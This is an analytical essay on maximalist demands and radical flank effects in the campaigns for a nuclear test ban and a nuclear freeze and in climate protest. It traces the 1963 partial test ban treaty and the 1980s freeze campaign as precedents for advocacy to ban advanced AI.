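# Maximalist demands in the nuclear freeze, disarmament and climate movements, and what they show about calls to ban AI

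## What a maximalist demand is and how its effect on allies can be measured

A maximalist demand is a demand to end or ban something completely when allies would accept limits on it. Between the 1950s and the 2020s, campaigners in the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere called for an end to all nuclear tests, new warheads, all nuclear weapons, nuclear power, or new oil and gas projects. Most had moderate allies, meaning groups, parties or officials who shared their concern but asked for less or used gentler methods.

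Campaigners and the sociologists who study them have long disagreed about whether maximalist demands help or hurt moderates. The question now also applies to AI ban advocacy, meaning campaigns to prohibit or halt the development of the most advanced AI, for a time or until stated conditions are met. Supporters and critics of such a ban both cite the older movements as precedents.

### Agenda, tactics and popularity

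Much of the disagreement starts with the word "radical," which scholars use in different senses. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, sorted these senses. A group may be radical in its methods, where direct action counts as more radical than conventional politics, and violence as more radical than either. It may be radical in how much change it seeks. Or it may be radical in its rhetoric and ideology, especially in refusing to compromise. A group's agenda (what it asks for) can be radical when its tactics (how it presses for it) are not, and vice versa.

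A demand's popularity is separate from how maximalist it is. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons entirely, and most Americans told pollsters they supported it. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group founded in 2022, blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh, and was widely disliked. Yet its main demand, that the government license no new oil, gas or coal projects, was narrower than its name suggests. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), only 17 of 250 people surveyed online could describe that demand with reasonable accuracy, so the public may be reacting to an agenda the group does not hold.

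Chenoweth and Schock reserve "maximalist" for campaigns to remove a government, end an occupation or secede, which are larger goals than those of any campaign against nuclear weapons or oil wells. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines, whose work most later studies of the subject build on, classifies a group as radical or moderate according to how legitimate its aims, rhetoric and tactics appear to relevant outside audiences. By that definition, a total ban with majority support is hardly radical. "Maximalist" is therefore a more useful word than "radical" for the scope of a demand, because the scope stays fixed while the demand's reception changes.

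### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's more radical part on support for its moderate part. It is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it. Jo Freeman applied the idea to the American women's movement in 1975, and Haines made the first systematic study of it, on the civil rights movement. In Haines's account, the radicals' actions change how outsiders such as voters, donors or officials treat the moderates, which can harm the moderates, benefit them or do some of each.

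*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's book on the civil rights movement and summarises its argument. White Americans had once regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People as radical. After more militant alternatives emerged, outside money flowed to the older organisations, and Congress passed laws they had long requested. Haines interpreted both as positive flank effects.

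Radicals affect moderates partly through bargaining. An official who faces a crisis may settle with the moderates because the alternative looks worse, or may use the radicals as grounds to repress everyone. Radicals also affect how onlookers see the moderates. Psychologists call it contrast when moderates look milder beside radicals, and assimilation when the association taints them. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) ties the positive flank effect to contrast and the negative one to assimilation.

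A small German experiment on a different subject helps explain when each occurs. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, asked 32 students with no party preference to rate the trustworthiness of politicians on an 11-point scale. Half of them first had to name people involved in the Barschel affair, a West German political scandal. Thinking about the scandal lowered trust in politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4. It raised trust in three named politicians who had no part in the affair from 4.9 to 5.6, though with eight students in each group, this increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The proposed explanation is that disgraced politicians belong to the category "politicians" and so lower its average, but an individual such as Norbert Blüm is a separate category, so people judge him by comparison with the disgraced politicians.

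By the same logic, a blockade could lower people's opinion of the climate movement as a whole while improving their opinion of a moderate charity within it. Moderates therefore have reason to distance themselves from radicals publicly, and according to Chenoweth and Schock, research on the Texas women's movement found that moderates there gained by doing so. Opponents have reason to link the two groups, as when a Conservative minister called Britain's Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

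Besides the flank effect, a maximalist demand might matter in other ways that don't require anyone to think better of the moderates. It may raise an issue's salience, the amount of attention it gets whatever people think of it. It may move the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without losing office for it. Or it may stigmatize an industry or weapon, so that people become ashamed to own, fund or defend it.

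### Four places to look for an effect

Critics of a radical campaign usually call it counterproductive, which can mean several things. Berglund and colleagues sort these meanings in a grid, by whether the effect is on public opinion or public policy, and whether it is on the demand or the movement itself.

| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Public opinion** | Do people turn against the policy the campaign wants? | Do people turn against the campaigners? |
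| **Public policy** | Does government move away from the policy? | Does government restrict or punish protest? |

A campaign can gain in one cell and lose in another. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which extreme protests risked antipathy towards the groups that staged them but might increase concern about climate change. That is a loss in the top right cell and a possible gain in the top left. For Just Stop Oil, Berglund and colleagues found no backlash against climate policy and a more ambiguous record in the right-hand column. People who disagree about whether the group "failed" or "worked" may be looking at different cells.

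The grid needs two refinements to measure effects on allies. First, it should separate the radical group from the wider movement, which share the right-hand column, because the flank effect is a difference between them. Greenpeace may gain members, for example, while the protesters on the motorway lose support. Second, it should divide "policy" into stages. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes setting the agenda, writing the bill, passing it and carrying it out, and reports that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. A demand may therefore put a subject before parliament without affecting the text that results.

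That review also warns against simply counting successes and failures. William Gamson, who pioneered the statistical study of protest groups, counted a group as successful in winning new advantages if it had mostly realised its goals. By that rule, a campaign for total abolition will nearly always count as a failure, even if it wins a great deal. Amenta and colleagues point out that groups with far-reaching goals are especially likely to miss their stated programme and still gain substantial benefits for the people they represent. Such groups can also provoke repression, which is a worse outcome than failure.

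### Why causes are hard to establish

If a campaign demands a ban and a government then adopts a limit, the claim that the demand produced the limit depends on what would have happened without the demand. The European Civic Forum (2023), a network of civil society groups, notes that it is hard to tell which of the many actors in a policy area brought about a decision, or whether other institutions would have enacted the policy anyway. The assessment also depends on when it is made, since a short-term gain may not last.

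Even in simple cases, it is hard to prove that a movement caused an outcome. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, sales fell, and within weeks the company dropped the plan. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on movement outcomes, Giugni (1998) treats this as an apparently obvious success but notes that we still can't rule out the influence of a third party, such as a politician who persuaded Shell in private.

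Maximalist demands add a further difficulty because their effect has to be compared with two counterfactuals, a world without the movement and a world in which the same people, with the same energy and money, asked for less. Evidence that a movement mattered does not show that its demand for a complete stop mattered, but many arguments from precedent treat it as if it did.

Moderates' success may also cause radicalism. Simpson and colleagues describe how a group losing attention to a successful moderate rival may turn to radical tactics as a last resort. A researcher who compares movements at a single moment would then find radicals alongside thriving moderates and conclude that the radicals had helped. Moderates may also soften their programme to distance themselves from an unpopular radical flank. Public opinion raises a similar problem, since a movement can spread concern about an issue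 but can also grow because concern is already rising.

A shock can also affect everyone at once. Between October and Christmas 1989, the Monday marches in Leipzig drew between 110,000 and 450,000 people, and East Germany's Communist government fell. Giugni argues, however, that Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the Soviet alliance did much to cause both the collapse and the scale of the protests. In nuclear and climate politics, reactor accidents, arms build-ups and wars can have a similar effect. They can enlarge the radical group, strengthen the moderates and change the government's mind, even if none of the three influences the others.

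Finally, researchers have mostly studied famous movements. Amenta and colleagues say the field consists mainly of case studies of the largest movements, which typically conclude that the movement was influential. Chenoweth and Schock likewise say that most of the positive findings on flank effects come from studies of single movements, often American. Studies that compare many cases have found less support for the theory. In Gamson's random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, which Chenoweth and Schock cite, less militant organisations were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones with the same interests existed. This difference would be expected if scholars tend to choose movements that won. The campaigns against nuclear tests, reactors and oil are also famous, so their histories probably have the same bias.

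### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can record what people believed at a given time and how opinion differed between groups of voters. Surveys repeated with the same wording before and after a protest can detect a change, but not what caused it if other news broke in the same week. Results also depend on how the survey is constructed. In the German experiment, students who had thought about the scandal and rated the three individuals first then rated politicians in general as more trustworthy, 5.5 against 4.1. Reversing the order of two questions had reversed the finding, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a flank effect from a single poll.

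Experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect. If researchers randomly assign people to read about a radical or a moderate group, then show everyone the same description of a third group, any systematic difference in how people rate the third group comes from what they read before. Simpson and colleagues also varied agenda and tactics independently, which almost never vary separately in historical cases, and found that tactics drove the effect. But their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which the researchers think may make people more likely to contrast the groups than to see them as alike. There was also no hostile newspaper or minister linking the two groups. Experiments like this measure first impressions, which are only one of many things that laws depend on.

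Archives are better evidence of motive and sequence. Letters, minutes and accounts can show who gave money to whom, what officials feared, and whether they discussed the radicals when they made a concession. But the records can have large gaps. Haines used the outside income of seven civil rights organisations as his measure, and Morgan notes that 46 percent of those figures were estimates or missing. Money is also only a proxy. Chenoweth and Schock object that funding is a short-term aim, and that a radical flank may increase the moderates' funding while damaging their chances in the long run.

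Time series track protest, opinion and policy over months or years, so they can show which changed first. A 2007 study by Giugni used them to examine the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995. According to Berglund and colleagues' summary, it found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. But even when one series changes first, an outside event may have caused both changes, and a count of protests does not show what the protesters demanded.

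Comparing many campaigns reduces the risk of generalizing from a few famous cases, but it relies on crude categories. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found no benefit from having an armed group alongside. All 106 had maximalist aims as they define the term, so the data can be used to study the effect of violence but not to compare large demands with small ones. Direct evidence on the effect of demands is scarcer. Giugni reports that one reanalysis of Gamson's 53 groups linked success to specific and limited goals. It considered each group's own success, so it does not show whether groups with larger goals helped others win.

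The literature therefore has much more to offer on radical tactics than on radical demands, and a good part of the case about demands has to rest on history. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank that studies social movements, argues that a single historical case deserves little weight and that a pattern which recurs across movements deserves much more. Patterns can only emerge if one puts the same questions to every campaign, including those that lost. Four will do for the campaigns from the test ban to Just Stop Oil:

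- What exactly did the campaign demand, as distinct from its slogan and its tactics?
- What did its moderate allies want at the time?
- What did governments, companies or courts actually concede, and did it last?
- What evidence connects the demand to the concession, beyond the fact that one came before the other?

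## The campaign to ban all nuclear tests and the partial treaty of 1963

In the 1950s and early 1960s, campaigners in many countries demanded an end to all nuclear weapons tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Historians and campaigners still disagree about whether the treaty was a step towards a full ban or an obstacle to one.

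### Fallout and the demand for a complete stop

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain routinely tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1958, with 231 such tests from 1953 to 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. The most notorious was Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but the yield was 15. Radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died.

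Fallout soon appeared in American cities and food. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and, by 1959, wheat and milk containing strontium-90, which the body absorbs as if it were calcium. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and serious birth defects in 200,000 children. In January 1958 he delivered a petition to end testing to the United Nations, with signatures he had gathered from more than 9,000 scientists. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

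The most important American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker leader, became its co-chairmen in 1957. SANE wanted all testing to end, but it pursued that goal mainly through lobbying and newspaper advertisements, one of which showed the childcare author Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. Its demand was popular. Boyer reports that by late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the current moratorium on testing to continue.

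SANE's political allies, such as the Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, also supported a test ban. The smaller demand, to ban only atmospheric tests, came largely from people who wanted to keep testing. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed such a ban inside the government in January 1959. In *Political Fallout*, a history of the fallout controversy, Higuchi (2020) finds that American opponents of arms control developed underground testing in these years to contain fallout without giving up tests.

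### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

American records show that the government worried about world opinion. President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States."

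Protest was one of several influences. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two powers did, which put pressure on Washington to reply. There was also a military case for stopping, because a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had just advised Eisenhower that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, and a halt would preserve that lead.

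In August Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would begin. All three powers rushed through their last tests and then stopped for nearly three years. France, which was not a party to the talks, held its first test in February 1960.

The best evidence that the demand for a complete ban mattered, as distinct from general alarm about fallout, is Dulles's response to McCone's proposal. Dulles called the proposal politically impossible. He argued that even if there was only a one in a hundred chance that Moscow would accept American terms, the United States had to keep asking for a comprehensive ban for the sake of public relations, or it would be blamed for the talks' failure. He was thinking of Soviet propaganda as well as groups like SANE, and the documents do not show how much each influenced him.

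### Why the comprehensive ban failed

Other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion from a distance, partly by sampling the air for debris. An underground explosion may release no debris, but it sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does, so the problem was to tell underground explosions from earthquakes.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They calculated that it could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. If the instruments could not identify an event, inspectors would have to visit the site. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a visit was necessary.

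The American government then lost confidence in the Geneva findings. Air Force analysts studied underground tests held that autumn and concluded that many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures. The analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that the error took years to discover. Meanwhile Edward Teller, the physicist directing the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a cheating state could muffle its explosions underground, though a scientist at the rival Los Alamos laboratory disagreed.

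The two governments also disagreed about who would control the inspections. Moscow at first wanted a veto over each one. In May 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a fixed number of visits instead, so that individual inspections would not need a vote. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to place a temporary moratorium on those. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the planned summit in Paris collapsed.

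Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, give the main offers that followed:

| Date | Annual inspections the United States wanted | Annual inspections the Soviet Union would allow |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to check a fifth of all unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Overestimating the number of Soviet earthquakes would therefore raise the number of inspections that seemed necessary. Khrushchev also thought he was meeting the American position, because he believed an American ambassador had told a Soviet minister that two to four inspections might be enough. But the ambassador told Kennedy he had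 mentioned only eight to ten.

By 1963 the two sides were close on the number of inspections. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, and Khrushchev had offered three. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested that the United States could accept three inspections for the whole country and ask for two more in the Kurile Islands alone. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner calculated that this arrangement would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country.

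A better formula would probably not have been enough. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." According to the US State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior US military officers, concluded in June 1963 that a comprehensive ban was incompatible with national security unless it had adequate on-site checks and exempted tests too small to detect. Burr and Montford believe that the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. The Senate could therefore have rejected a comprehensive treaty with five inspections even if it had been signed in Moscow.

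### The partial treaty and its price

The moratorium had already ended. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, the four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962.

In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Moscow rejected the first two offers, saying it wanted a comprehensive ban, although it had just resumed atmospheric testing when it rejected the 1961 offer. Insisting on a full ban thus delayed the partial one, and the nuclear powers released a great deal of fallout in the meantime.

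The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reduce tensions. Kennedy also hoped a treaty would make it harder for China and others to acquire the bomb. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, stresses Cousins's role. The SANE co-chairman, a leader of the campaign for a complete ban, helped to negotiate the partial one. With Kennedy's approval, he carried messages between the two leaders, then helped write the president's conciliatory speech of June 1963.

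On 2 July Khrushchev accepted the idea of a limited ban. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he refused even one inspection. The negotiators turned to a treaty that needed no inspections and finished it in ten days.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, well above the two-thirds it required. The Joint Chiefs had given their support on four conditions, or "safeguards", set out in the US State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*:

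- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programmes of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and monitoring Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing that he would meet these conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 report for members of Congress, says his promises were instrumental in winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and, through him, the Senate. The government thus secured the partial ban by promising to continue tests that the full ban would have stopped.

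It kept that commitment. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period includes almost three years of moratorium, but it shows that the treaty did not slow the programme. In 1971 a Pentagon official said that underground tests since 1963 had made possible the Poseidon and Minuteman III missile systems, which would otherwise have been a fraction as effective against defended targets. A treaty negotiated in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, still ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

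The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to sign. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980.

### Did the partial victory drain the campaign?

Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty reduced public pressure for a comprehensive ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Wittner agrees that the pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major concern.

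The timing supports them. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. In January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* wrote that Americans' search for solutions "did not last long". The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965.

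The Vietnam War is the main rival explanation for the campaign's decline. In a 1969 poll, 63 percent named Vietnam among the country's most important problems and 2 percent named nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. But the major American escalation came in February 1965, after much of the decline had already happened. The war is therefore probably a better explanation for the campaign's failure to recover than for its decline, although some student activists had switched causes as early as autumn 1963.

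SANE had also damaged itself. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd alleged that communists had infiltrated it, and its board responded by barring communists from membership. Pauling and other directors resigned, and the student branch broke away. Boyer sees this as one reason the student radicals of the later 1960s took up so little of the older campaign. But the split cannot explain the sudden drop in protest in 1963 and 1964, because protest had increased after it.

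The thaw between Washington and Moscow is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it coincided with the treaty and was partly a result of it. People may have relaxed because war looked less likely, regardless of any change in fallout. But according to Boyer, opposition to testing before 1963 had usually grown when tensions eased, so by that pattern the thaw should have helped the campaign.

The treaty therefore probably did contribute to the collapse, partly because of how the campaigners had argued. As Higuchi shows, they put contaminated milk and children at the centre of their case. That was an objection to fallout, and a ban on atmospheric tests met it almost completely. The ban gave supporters who had joined to protect their children what they wanted, and left those who wanted to end the arms race without their best means of recruiting.

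This does not mean campaigners should have rejected the treaty. Khrushchev would accept no inspections, and the Joint Chiefs would not accept a full ban without them, so the alternative in 1963 was probably more atmospheric testing. The treaty probably did its harm later. The Joint Chiefs had worried that "euphoria" would weaken the West's military effort, but it seems to have weakened the disarmament movement instead, and there was little public pressure to limit underground tests.

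### The case for the treaty as a real gain

Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld's view that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Higuchi thinks historians have undervalued the ecological benefit. He considers the treaty one of the first cases in which a divided world reversed a global environmental change caused by humans, decades before the ozone agreements. It also established a lasting norm against atmospheric tests. International pressure helped push France and China to stop them, and no newly declared nuclear state has ever conducted one. Higuchi adds that underground testing hid from the public the continuing harm the arms race did to health and the environment.

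Wittner calls the treaty a turning point that reduced Cold War hostility, showed that arms control was possible and led to a series of later agreements, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the comprehensive test ban. Those agreements did come after the treaty, but this is weak evidence that it caused them, because the thaw that produced the 1963 treaty could also have produced the next few. The benefit to public health is much easier to establish, since it followed directly from ending most atmospheric tests.

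### The full ban after 1963

The demand for a complete ban became prominent again in the 1980s. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, the new Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet tests. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* notes that he extended the halt through 1986 and that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had become one of his close advisers. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of Western and Soviet scientists and doctors had an important influence on Soviet arms control policy, though many observers consider that influence negligible.

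President Reagan, unlike Eisenhower, did not reciprocate. His administration wanted to develop new weapons, and officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan, according to a participant's memoir, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021). Velikhov and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, responded with a joint project to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but small tests. In September 1987 its scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the main Soviet test site to test how well their stations detected them. Instruments kept improving, and by 2003 monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton.

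SANE and the nuclear freeze campaign, whose wider demand included an end to testing, collected more than a million signatures in three months for a joint American and Soviet halt to testing. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) reports that more than 13,000 people, including Cortright, were later arrested at the Nevada test site between 1985 and 1988. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut funding for all but the smallest tests. It passed similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate blocked them each time.

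In 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a nine-month moratorium, an end to testing after 1996 and negotiations for a comprehensive treaty. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure, but its sponsors had attached it to a bill funding a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it. The United States has not held a nuclear test explosion since September 1992. Cortright credits years of activism for the measure's passage. The end of the Cold War probably changed more votes, since the Senate had rejected similar proposals during it, but campaigners and their allies in Congress had kept a bill ready for when it could pass.

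The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, almost four decades after SANE's first advertisement. The United States signed it, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting "present". As in 1963, the Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on a set of safeguards. In 1963 those safeguards could compensate the treaty's opponents with continued testing. A full ban ruled that out, and many opponents believed that only testing could guarantee that the weapons worked.

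By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The treaty still has no legal force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes all the signatories as compliant. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed, have all tested nuclear weapons since 1996.

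That restraint is now less secure. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which they deny. Resumption was still a threat in November 2026, when Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that monitors compliance with the treaty, warned in Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026) that a single test could set off a "domino effect".

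## The nuclear freeze campaign in the United States, 1980 to 1987

The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together, which was a larger demand than a test ban. By 1983, about seven in ten Americans, most large churches and the House of Representatives supported a freeze. It never became policy, and historians disagree about how much the campaign influenced President Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze.

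### Forsberg's Call

The freeze proposal came from Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher who had started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. A book extract published by Macmillan describes how she learned there that the test-ban talks had stalled with one side proposing seven inspections and the other three, and wondered why they had not settled on five. The extract traces the freeze's even-handed approach to this experience.

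By 1979 several pacifist groups were calling for a unilateral American moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That December Forsberg urged them to make it bilateral. If they did, she recalled telling them, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes this from an interview with her twenty years later.

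Forsberg and three pacifist groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It asked both governments to adopt "an immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter from a 1985 study of arms control, sets out what she meant in practice. Both countries would stop:

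- making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons
- testing nuclear weapons and assembling warheads
- testing, producing and deploying missiles that carry nuclear warheads
- adding aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons

Under the proposed freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union could maintain and replace existing weapons until they agreed on reductions. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping its buildup. She also argued that the next generation of missiles would make nuclear war more likely in a crisis, because they would be better at destroying the other side's weapons.

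She also believed that a freeze would be easier to verify by existing means, such as satellites, than the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which had limited missile launchers. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) were less confident. Deployments and full missile tests were fairly easy to observe, but production was not, and monitoring it might require on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had often resisted. The production ban, which did most to make the freeze a complete stop, was also the hardest part to verify.

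### Making a complete stop respectable

Forsberg told Time (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*) that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people." A bilateral freeze avoided the objection that the United States would stop its nuclear buildup while the Soviet Union continued. The campaign's plan for 1980 to 1984 was to win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then "Middle America," before entering electoral politics.

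Supporters in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze measure on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it carried 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Reagan on the same day.

The campaign held its first national conference in Washington in March 1981. Its coordinator, Randy Kehler, had gone to prison as a war resister, but he was anxious to keep the movement in the mainstream. The organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up headquarters in St. Louis, Missouri, in the middle of the country. The campaign's demand was maximalist in scope, but its tactics were conventional, and it asked the Soviet Union to do everything it asked of the United States.

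The campaign grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It lost only in Arizona and three localities. According to *The SDI*, an archival study (Santese, 2023), the campaign counted 11.6 million votes for the freeze and 7.9 million against.

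By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. The National Council of Churches, the Roman Catholic Church and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, had also endorsed it.

Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favour of a freeze and 20 percent against, almost the same as in 1982. But the campaign may not have created this support. In June 1981, Gallup had already found 72 percent in favour of an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. Few people had heard of the freeze by then, and a Newsweek poll found that 43 percent were still unaware of it in March 1982. The questions differed, but the results suggest that the campaign mainly made the issue more prominent and gave people a way to vote for something they already wanted.

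Support was also weaker at the ballot box, at about 60 percent overall. In California, the campaign spent around $2 million on advertising and Reagan campaigned against the measure, which passed by only 52 percent to 48.

The National Academies attribute the movement's growth partly to the simplicity of its demand, but also to Reagan's military build-up, his officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war and his delay in opening arms talks. No comparable mass movement formed behind the smaller demand of ratifying the SALT II treaty, which had awaited Senate approval since 1979. This is some evidence that demanding a complete stop attracted more people than demanding a limit, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also hurt SALT II.

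### The freeze in Congress

On 10 March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution, with an identical version in the House. The resolution was already milder than the Call, because it asked the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze rather than to freeze immediately. It had no legal force.

Reagan backed a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, which would freeze the arsenals only after both sides had cut them to equal and much lower levels. He said that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze at current levels would lock in its advantage. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that his endorsement had shifted the debate from whether to freeze to whether to freeze before or after reductions. The endorsement was a success for the campaign's language, but the resolution would have let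 Reagan's build-up continue in the meantime.

Moderate allies who had supported SALT were divided over the freeze. Some endorsed it, while others objected that it would take years to negotiate and would distract from more promising measures, such as SALT II. A third group shared those doubts but supported the freeze anyway to press Reagan to resume negotiations.

In August 1982 the House replaced its freeze resolution with one that put reductions first. After the November elections, supporters of the freeze claimed it had gained them 20 to 30 House seats. Unemployment was close to 11 percent at the time, which probably accounts for many of those gains.

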